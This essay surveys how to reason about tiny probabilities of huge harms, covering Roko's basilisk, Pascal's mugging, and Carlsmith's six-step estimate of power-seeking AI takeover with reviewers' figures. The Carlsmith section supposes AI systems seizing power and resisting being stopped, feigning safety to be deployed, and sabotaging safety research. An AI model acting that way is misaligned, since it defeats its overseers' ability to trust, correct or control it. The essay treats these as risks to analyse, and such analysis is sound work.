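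Slate, an online magazine, published the suggestion that belief in the basilisk was just a "referendum on autism". The survey found that autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about it, but the association was much stronger for people with anxiety disorders, and especially for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. These results suggest that how much someone worries about the basilisk depends partly on how prone they are to worry in general, but they don't show whether the argument is sound.

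LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user who is worried about such threats about once a month, according to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. In its author's experience, more explanation rarely helps, because the person soon thinks of another special case that nobody has ruled out. The post argues that if thinking about these threats were dangerous, it would be best to stop, and otherwise worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. As first guesses at what might help, it suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends, and seeing a therapist or psychiatrist if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive. The author also knows roughly a hundred people who take the underlying decision theory seriously and aren't worried about the basilisk.

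## Very small probabilities attached to very large harms

The standard way to weigh a risk is by its expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a person gives Roko's basilisk one chance in 125 million of punishing them, and the punishment would be a billion times as bad as helping the AI, the expected harm is eight times as bad as helping. It then seems that the person should help, assuming that helping removes the danger and that no rival AI would punish them for it. Even if the person lowers their probability a thousandfold, anyone can imagine a punishment a million times worse, which would make the expected harm larger than before.

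Yudkowsky described the general problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He named it after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky's version uses only finite numbers. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the chance that they aren't would have to be unimaginably small to bring the expected number of deaths below one.

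### The mugger's arithmetic

The numbers are easier to follow in a dialogue by Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a reward instead. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal gives one chance in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) to his having them and keeping his promises. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return for the wallet:

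expected gain = 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands over his wallet because he wants to maximize his expected number of happy days. The same reasoning applies to a threat. Suppose Pascal assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to the mugger causing 10¹⁸ days of misery if he refuses, and a day of misery is as bad as a happy day is good. Refusing then loses him the equivalent of 100 happy days in expectation, compared with one for handing over the wallet.

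Yudkowsky later objected that Bostrom's number is too small to show the problem he had in mind. He would give less than one chance in 10¹⁸ to a random person having such powers, so the expected reward would be worth less than the wallet. He worried that a short description can specify a number too large for any ordinary probability to offset. On a common view of rational belief, a hypothesis's prior probability halves with each extra bit (a one or a zero) needed to describe it. A story that takes 332 bits gets a prior of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, low enough to offset a threat against a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people. To offset a threat against a googolplex people (a 1 followed by a googol zeroes), the story would have to take more than a googol bits to describe, but the stranger can make this threat in one sentence.

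It is also not enough to say that paying might just as easily cause the deaths. With stakes this large, the two possibilities would cancel out only if their probabilities were almost exactly equal, and Yudkowsky thinks the stranger's words alone would make them differ enough to matter.

### Claims that become less likely as they get bigger

Most people would find a threat against a googolplex people harder to believe than a threat against ten. Pascal reasons this way in Bostrom's dialogue. He gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will return with ten times the money, and a much lower chance that he will return with 2,000 times. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) notes that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. If the probability always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. But Pascal needs a reason to believe that it does, apart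 from his wish to keep his money.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested one, that very few people can decide the fate of very many others. Yudkowsky gives a numerical version in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Suppose that at most ten people can be responsible for any one event, and that at most ten events can decide any one person's fate. In a world of N people, there are then at most 100N pairs of a person and someone responsible for their fate. Anyone responsible for X people accounts for X of these pairs, so at most 100N/X people can have that much power. The chance that a randomly chosen person has it is at most 100/X, so the expected number of people they affect in this way is at most 100, however large X is.

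Five dollars would be a bargain for saving even one life in expectation, so Yudkowsky also keeps the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses. Together, the two penalties let a person refuse the mugger, but they can also make a true claim impossible to believe. Yudkowsky imagines that the stranger opens a fiery hole in the sky and offers to rearrange the planets. Someone who had given the stranger's claim a prior of one in a googolplex would still be sure it was a lie, because a century of the strongest evidence human senses could take in would not overcome that prior. The same person would have to reject a simple theory of physics that fitted every observation if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

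Such a person might still pay. Seeing a hole in the sky that is a billion times more likely to appear if the stranger is honest would also multiply the expected number of lives at stake by a billion. The person would then hand over five dollars while practically certain that it would achieve nothing. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious and says he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong. He thinks Hanson's reason is the best anyone has offered, but says the problem is still "wide-open".

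The penalty causes much less trouble with numbers that fit inside the visible universe. Yudkowsky estimates a prior of about 10⁻⁶⁸ that the hundred billion humans who have lived so far are responsible for 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send about a million bits a second.

Hanson's argument is also based on the number of people affected, so it doesn't directly cover an AI that threatens to torture one person for an enormously long time. Yudkowsky thinks one can apply it to events instead. One could then argue that very few moments in anyone's existence can determine what happens in so many other moments.

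### Limits on how bad things can be

Another answer is that utility is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be, however many people suffer or for however long. If nothing can be more than a trillion times as bad as losing five dollars, it is never worth paying five dollars to avoid a threat with a probability below one in a trillion. But as Kosonen observes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), a very high limit can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. A limit of a trillion would not allow the person who gave the basilisk one chance in 125 million to dismiss it, because that probability is far above one in a trillion.

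The main drawback of a limit on how bad an outcome can be is that someone who accepts it becomes almost indifferent to further suffering near the limit. Suppose that ten billion years of misery is almost as bad as anything can be. A person with this view would rather face a 50% chance of 10⁸⁰ years of misery than a 50.1% chance of ten billion years. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially skeptical of such a limit for suffering, because each additional year of misery doesn't seem less bad than the last.

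Bounded utility can also make unlikely possibilities more important. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a near-perfect society whose historians describe a long and happy past but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide terrible events. The society can either help everyone a little or choose an option that would help a few people, but only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already close to the upper limit on utility, and helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second option might therefore rank higher, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

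### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this policy whatever the stakes. The policy matches how people treat the mugger, but it is hard to state without absurd results. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a machine is about to kill one person chosen at random from ten million. Each person has a one in ten million chance of being killed, so someone who considered the deaths separately would ignore all of them, although one is certain to happen.

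Beckstead and Thomas consider a better rule, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of the possible outcomes, up to a fixed total probability. This handles the machine correctly, because someone dies whichever person it picks. But the exact threshold still matters far too much, since the rule gives more weight to one death with a probability just above the threshold than to the destruction of the Earth with a probability just below it. And once the mugger has offered enough evidence to get past the threshold, he can again name any number he likes.

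### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas also give a reason to think that every answer will have some unwelcome consequence. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of one percent. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living even one more day.

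To avoid this, a person must refuse at least one trade that looks excellent by itself, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone with bounded utility stops when ten times as many years would be hardly any better. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million accepts the first 13,808 trades and refuses the next, although it is no worse than the others. By then they have already exchanged a certain year of life for about a one-in-a-million chance of a much longer one.

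Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a person who accepts every trade must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, to any finite reward they could have for certain. Kosonen explains how others could also take their money. Suppose they own a ticket for a game whose prizes are all finite but have no upper limit, and whose expected value is infinite. Whatever prize they win, they would pay $100 to swap it for a ticket to a slightly worse game of the same kind. If they foresee this, they will pay $50 beforehand to prevent themselves from swapping, even though they could keep the prize for free.

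Philosophers disagree about which of these costs to accept. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) accepts the long shots, partly on the grounds that rejecting them makes our choices depend on distant events, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the difficulties also affect those who accept long shots, and that we needn't worry much about tiny probabilities of enormous value. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) argues for a position in between, on which rational people must often go by expected value in real life, and so must sometimes give great weight to small probabilities, but have some freedom in sufficiently extreme cases.

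### Can anyone justify one in a trillion?

Any rule for small probabilities is hard to apply if people can't tell how small their probabilities should be. No forecaster's track record could support a figure of one in a trillion, because someone who made one forecast every second would need almost 32,000 years to make a trillion forecasts.

A scientific argument can yield a figure this low, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of the harm only if the argument is sound. For a harm X, the full probability is:

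P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose an argument gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a trillion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻¹² × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is about one in a million, a million times the original figure. It would still be about one in a million if the argument had given one in a billion, as in Ord and colleagues' example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. With the same two doubts about the argument, even these become about one in a million.

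One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. An argument's calculations may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model may leave something out. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Or the underlying theory may be incomplete. Lord Kelvin, who did not know that radioactivity heats the Earth, calculated that it was only 20 to 40 million years old.

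### How far to raise a small probability

The weakest part of the calculation is the probability of the harm if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues say that this is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw, and their one in a thousand is only an illustration. Keeping the other two inputs the same, the result depends heavily on it:

| Probability of the harm if the argument is unsound | Overall probability |
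|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 2 in a trillion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion |

A flaw in an argument that something is safe isn't evidence that it is dangerous. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists estimated that the risk of its turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was less than two in a billion per year. They reasoned partly from the survival of the Earth and other bodies in space despite natural collisions. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning: people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When they corrected for this, their estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

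Ord and colleagues also consider the chance that their own method is wrong. If there is a 90% chance that one should accept the figure of one in a trillion and a 10% chance that one should raise it to one in a million, the average is about one in ten million. This is still 100,000 times the original figure, but it again relies on the guess about what happens if the argument is unsound.

The formula also doesn't give every strange claim a minimum probability of one in a million. Suppose ten million strangers each claim to be the only person with magic powers. At most one of them can be right, so the probabilities of their claims can't add up to more than one. Giving each claim a probability of one in a million would make the total ten. Yudkowsky makes this point in reply to a mugger who asks whether anyone can be so sure. We will be wrong about some things, but that doesn't justify raising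 the probability of whatever claim someone happens to put to us. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* similarly criticizes people who give an implausible claim a substantial probability without offering significant new evidence for it.

Ord and colleagues address a related worry, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil in case this destroyed the world. They reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the expected losses cancel out.

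People can sometimes justify very small probabilities. Lottery organizers can know that a ticket has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of winning because they know how many combinations there are and how the draw works. When nobody can count the possibilities, several independent arguments can help. Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings gave three reasons why black holes at the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't destroy the Earth, each meant to work even if the earlier ones failed. If three arguments are independent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. But someone who rejects the basilisk for three reasons can't multiply the probabilities this way if all three reasons depend on the same view of how rational agents respond to threats, because a single mistake in that view could undermine them all.

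## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI takeover

When two people estimate their chance of being simulated or punished by an AI, they usually divide the estimate into different steps, which makes it hard to find where they disagree. The best record of many people assigning probabilities to the same chain of speculative steps is for another question, whether AI systems will permanently take power from humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split this question into six steps and gave a probability for each. About thirty other people have since given their own probabilities for these steps.

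### The six premises

Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended may try to gain power and stop people from taking it back.

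He asks whether all of the following will come true by 2070. Each probability in the middle column is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
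| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good the future could realistically be | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for takeovers that don't fit the chain, such as one by a system that somebody built out of scientific curiosity even though there was no strong incentive to.

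Carlsmith gave 80% to strong incentives because planning seems necessary or very helpful for many tasks people want AI to do. The remaining 20% is mostly the chance that collections of specialized programs could do these tasks without planning.

Carlsmith found it especially hard to judge how difficult it would be to build safe systems. He expected it to be very difficult to build one that would never seek power under any circumstances, but the premise covers only the circumstances a system will actually encounter. Developers might train away most of the dangerous behavior, and tests might reveal much of the rest. But a system might pretend to be safe so that people would use it, or a company might knowingly take the risk to keep up with its competitors.

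If safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones and the incentives are strong, Carlsmith thinks the least careful companies will probably use dangerous ones, so he puts the probability of a trillion dollars of damage at 65%. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far less severe than all of humanity losing power. After a disaster of that size, governments might ban some systems and developers might fix others, so he gives only a 40% chance that the damage would grow into a complete takeover.

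Carlsmith was not very confident in these numbers. His overall estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about AI, and that detailed pictures of the future like his usually turn out to be wrong.

### Where other people disagree

Open Philanthropy invited reviews from twelve people, including the philosophers Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace and the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda. Later the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people whose past forecasts had proved unusually accurate, to assess the same premises. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a platform with other superforecasters, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians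 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

The table gives everyone's answers as percentages, but leaves out three reviewers who didn't give a number for every premise.

| | Possible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Safety much harder | $1 trillion damage | Humans lose power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
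| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
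| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that all three are true, twice his 21%. Their estimate of the chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 was close to his, at about 10% compared with 13.5%. They were much less pessimistic about the last two premises, giving a 5% chance that such damage would grow until humans lost power, compared with his 40%, and a 40% chance that this loss of power would be a catastrophe, compared with his 95%. He thinks whether it would be a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics, since the answer depends on how good a future run by AI systems would be, and he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

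The superforecasters' medians for the individual steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole chain was 1%. These figures can be consistent, because the median of several people's products can differ from the product of their medians. For example, if three people estimate two steps, one might give 20% and 80%, another 80% and 20%, and the third 20% for both. Their products are 16%, 16% and 4%, with a median of 16%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

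More puzzlingly, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the systems Carlsmith describes would be possible by 2070, but in a separate question gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by the same date. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith doubted that they differ enough to explain the gap.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' lower numbers. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he reasoned that the lower numbers had to make him at least slightly less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried.

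Thorstad's estimate is about one in 4.5 million, and it differs from the others mostly because of the two premises he found least likely. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humans could lose power permanently. If he had given each of these premises 40%, as Carlsmith did, his estimate would have been 0.7%, about 32,000 times as high.

Two people can also reach the same total for opposite reasons. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimated the overall risk at 2%, though Wallace gave no number for the final premise. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that the systems would become possible by 2070, but a 95% chance that they would cause a trillion dollars of damage if the earlier premises were true. The engineer gave a 90% chance that the systems would become possible, but only a 10% chance of the damage, because warnings from earlier failures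 might lead people to fix the problem. Learning that the systems were possible would therefore raise Wallace's estimate to about 17%, but the engineer's to only about 2.5%.

Nate Soares gave the highest estimate. He answered a shorter version of the chain, which Carlsmith had written partly to check whether the number of steps was affecting his result:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
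| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones take power from humans, causing an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| **All three** | **about 5%** | **77%** |

Little of this gap comes from disagreement about when the systems will arrive. If Soares had used Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise, his estimate would still have been 59%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says he expects AI abilities to increase in jumps. He argues that a system with 90% of the knowledge needed to build microscopic machines can't build ones that are 90% as effective, but a system with all of it might be able to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that the first aircraft flew only a few hundred feet and that later aircraft improved gradually.

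This disagreement affects how much people could learn from early failures. If abilities increase gradually, there may be many systems that can do serious damage but are too weak to take over, and people can correct their mistakes. Soares thinks there will be few such systems if abilities jump.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought that even his 77% was probably too low, partly because he might have committed the multiple-stage fallacy. This is the alleged error of making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and giving each too low a conditional probability. Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination.

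In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the nomination, from an early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance of being nominated (more precisely, 1.6%), as quoted in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). By late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%, and he won the nomination.

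Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* divides the error into three parts. The first is failing to use proper conditional probabilities. To estimate Trump's chances at the fifth stage, Silver needed to imagine a candidate who had already survived four stages and was therefore probably stronger than the one he saw in August. Silver knew how conditional probability works, but people tend to change their minds much less when they only imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen.

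The second part is overlooking other routes to the outcome. Trump won enough delegates before the convention to avoid a fight there, so he never had to survive the sixth stage. Takeover can also bypass a step, for instance if someone accidentally releases a dangerous system that nobody would have chosen to use.

Third, people avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps lowers the result. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and someone splits it into twenty steps. The steps must then have an average conditional probability of about 99.5%. A person who won't give any step more than 95% will get at most 36% instead of 90%. Someone who wants a low answer can therefore lower it by listing more steps.

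Carlsmith's reviewers mostly avoided extremes. Ten of them gave exact numbers for at least five of the six premises, and 54 of their 59 answers were between 10% and 95%. The right answers may lie in that range, but someone who never goes above 95% can't get an overall estimate above 74% from six premises, whatever the evidence, and so could never reach Soares's 77%.

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his direct estimate of the overall risk was 65%. He was among the reviewers who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

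The Trump example is weaker evidence against multiplying than it first appears. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and Arbital accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver's early figures were subjective odds turned into percentages, because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers too little data for a statistical model. Silver later thought he should have started at 10–12%, a claim discussed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). Giving Trump about 69% at each stage instead of 50% would have produced 11%.

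### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's other example is the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics will work. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope of reviving them later. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman noted that people he knew had guessed anything from one in two to less than one in a million, without giving reasons. He therefore listed the things that could go wrong and estimated the probability of each.

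In Kaufman's *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, six people fill in such a list. Their estimates of success range from 65% to about one in 1,500, which was Kaufman's own. He differed most from the others on whether current methods preserve enough of the brain. He gave a 95% chance that they don't, while the most optimistic person gave 0%, and this alone accounts for a factor of twenty between their estimates. Kaufman had become more pessimistic on this point after reading a comment on LessWrong, so dividing up the question at least showed which evidence the answer depended on.

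Yudkowsky called the cryonics breakdown an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a preserved person would cost too much, because a society advanced enough to do it would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered other routes, but put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are toxic. He wasn't looking for a low answer, and would have signed up for cryonics if the result had been high enough.

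Kaufman conceded that his first attempt had included so many categories of "other" problems that these alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He also agreed that it is hard to revise one's beliefs enough when imagining that several steps have succeeded, and took this as a reason to trust such estimates less.

He still thinks the method is good. Businesses often estimate what share of people will become customers by estimating how many will get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can usually count how many people completed each step in the past. Nobody can do this for cryonics or AI takeover, so the method's success in business is only limited evidence that it works for those questions.

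### Why the multiplication isn't at fault

Yudkowsky called the method "doomed" and advised people not to use it. But the chain rule is a theorem, so the product of the conditional probabilities is right, however many steps there are, if each one is right and the premises cover every way the event can happen. A result that is too low must come from wrong conditional probabilities or from routes to the event that the premises leave out.

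Estimating takeover directly, instead of through a chain of steps, doesn't remove these problems. Carlsmith points out that someone who does this may overlook how many things have to happen first, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Estimating the probability of survival instead can reverse the bias. In Soares's disjunctive model, humanity survives only if everything goes right, so a cautious person who assigns 80% to each of six requirements gets only a 26% chance of survival.

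The reviewers' answers suggest one reason why good conditional probabilities are hard to produce. Ten reviewers estimated both the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build and the chance that humans would lose power. The five who put the first at 65% or more put the second at 76% on average, compared with 35% for the other five. Ten invited people are too few to establish a general pattern, but one could arise because someone who expects sudden jumps in ability will expect both that developers will miss problems and that nobody will have time to correct them.

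These connections matter to anyone who is unsure whose picture of AI is right. Suppose someone gives Kokotajlo's six answers and Garfinkel's a 50% chance each of being correct. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, so the person's credence in takeover should be the average of these, 22%. As with Bostrom's formula, one has to calculate the result under each view before averaging. Averaging the two answers to each premise first and then multiplying would give only 7.7%.

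The chain rule gives the same 22% if the person revises their opinion of the two views at each step. Kokotajlo's numbers imply a 47% chance that the first four premises are all true, and Garfinkel's imply 1.8%. If all four came true, the person should become 96% confident in Kokotajlo's view and assign a 93% probability to humans then losing power. A simple average of Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's probabilities for that step is only 62.5%. So even someone who thinks a premise is at most 50% likely today may need to give it a very high probability conditional on the earlier premises.

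### Revisions to the estimate

The reviewers and superforecasters gave these probabilities between 2021 and 2023, so they don't reflect later progress in AI. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report that raised his own estimate to more than 10%, without explaining which premises had changed. Even if he had become certain that the systems were possible and that there were strong incentives to build them, his other four numbers would multiply to only 9.9%. He must have become more worried about at least one of those four premises, or about takeovers that don't fit the chain.

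In November 2025 Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and other AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This estimate has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it isn't directly comparable with the original 5%.

He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he knew for making superintelligent AI safe, and this had made him more pessimistic. The plan depends either on the luck of safety not requiring major scientific advances in a short time, or on weaker AI systems making those advances for us. People may struggle to check these systems' work, and some of the systems might try to sabotage it. Researchers also couldn't learn from failures that would be fatal, and they would be working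 under intense commercial and political pressure. Most of these are reasons to think that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones. Raising the probability of that premise from 40% to 80% in the original estimate, with no other changes, would double the result to about 10%.

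## Replacing single numbers with ranges in a chain

A chain estimate normally has one number for each step, even if the person estimating would find a number five times smaller almost as plausible. In a Monte Carlo simulation, that person instead gives each step a range and decides how likely each part of the range is. A computer then draws a value for every step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible answers.

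### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) applied this method to the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations despite the many stars in our galaxy. People often approach the puzzle with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. These include the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets where life begins, and how long civilizations last.

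The paper starts with a simpler example, in which the probability that intelligent life arises around a given star is the product of nine factors. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for each factor, the probability is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when the researchers drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations, because draws with hundreds or thousands offset the many draws with hardly any.

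For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues first collected published estimates of each factor and combined them at random, which gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They then used ranges based on their own reading of the science, which gave a mean of 27 million civilizations but a median of only 0.32. The chance that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe, even before they took into account that nobody has detected any aliens. They concluded that we shouldn't be surprised to find no sign of other civilizations.

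Fodor, in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, objects that this result depends largely on one factor, the share of planets where life begins, and that Sandberg and colleagues model it in an unusual way without clearly justifying it. They gave the underlying rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They report that with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, the chance of being alone in the galaxy is still 41%. Their result therefore doesn't require many uncertain factors, but it depends heavily on how low that one range goes.

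Fodor also thinks that multiplying many small numbers, most of which can't exceed 1, is biased toward low answers. Multiplication isn't biased if the ranges are right. But multiplying ranges that can come arbitrarily close to 0 and can't exceed 1 will produce many tiny products, so the low end of each range needs as much justification as the rest.

### Why the mean and the median differ

Suppose an event requires three independent steps, each with a probability between 1% and 100%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 1% and 10% is as likely as one between 10% and 100%. The median for each step is 10%, and because the ranges are symmetric on this scale, the median of the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The mean for each step is about 21.5%, so the mean of the product is 0.215 × 0.215 × 0.215, or about 1%.

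The mean is ten times the median because a high draw raises an average by more than an equally likely low draw reduces it. For example, the product is as likely to be around ten times the median (1%) as around a tenth of it (0.01%), and the average of those two values is about 0.5%, five times the median. Only one draw in 48 gives a product above 10%, but these draws contribute about 42% of the mean.

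Someone deciding what to do about a single event should use the mean. If a coin toss selects one of two urns, and 1% of the balls in the first and 50% of those in the second are red, the chance of drawing a red ball is 25.5%, halfway between the two. Likewise, the person who gave a 20% chance to simulations being common had a credence of about 20% in being simulated, although their median estimate of the simulated share was practically zero.

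### Bates's estimate of AI catastrophe

Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used the same method to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. He adapted Carlsmith's six premises by assuming AGI had been invented and removing the 2070 deadline. He also added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause by deliberately giving an AI a harmful task.

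Bates got the probabilities by surveying readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Scott Alexander's blog. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step, given the ones above | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
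| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It encounters situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently takes power from practically all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| **All six** | **18.7%** |

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took a randomly chosen respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers, so a single estimate could combine answers from six different people. His headline result was a 1.6% risk. About half of the simulated estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

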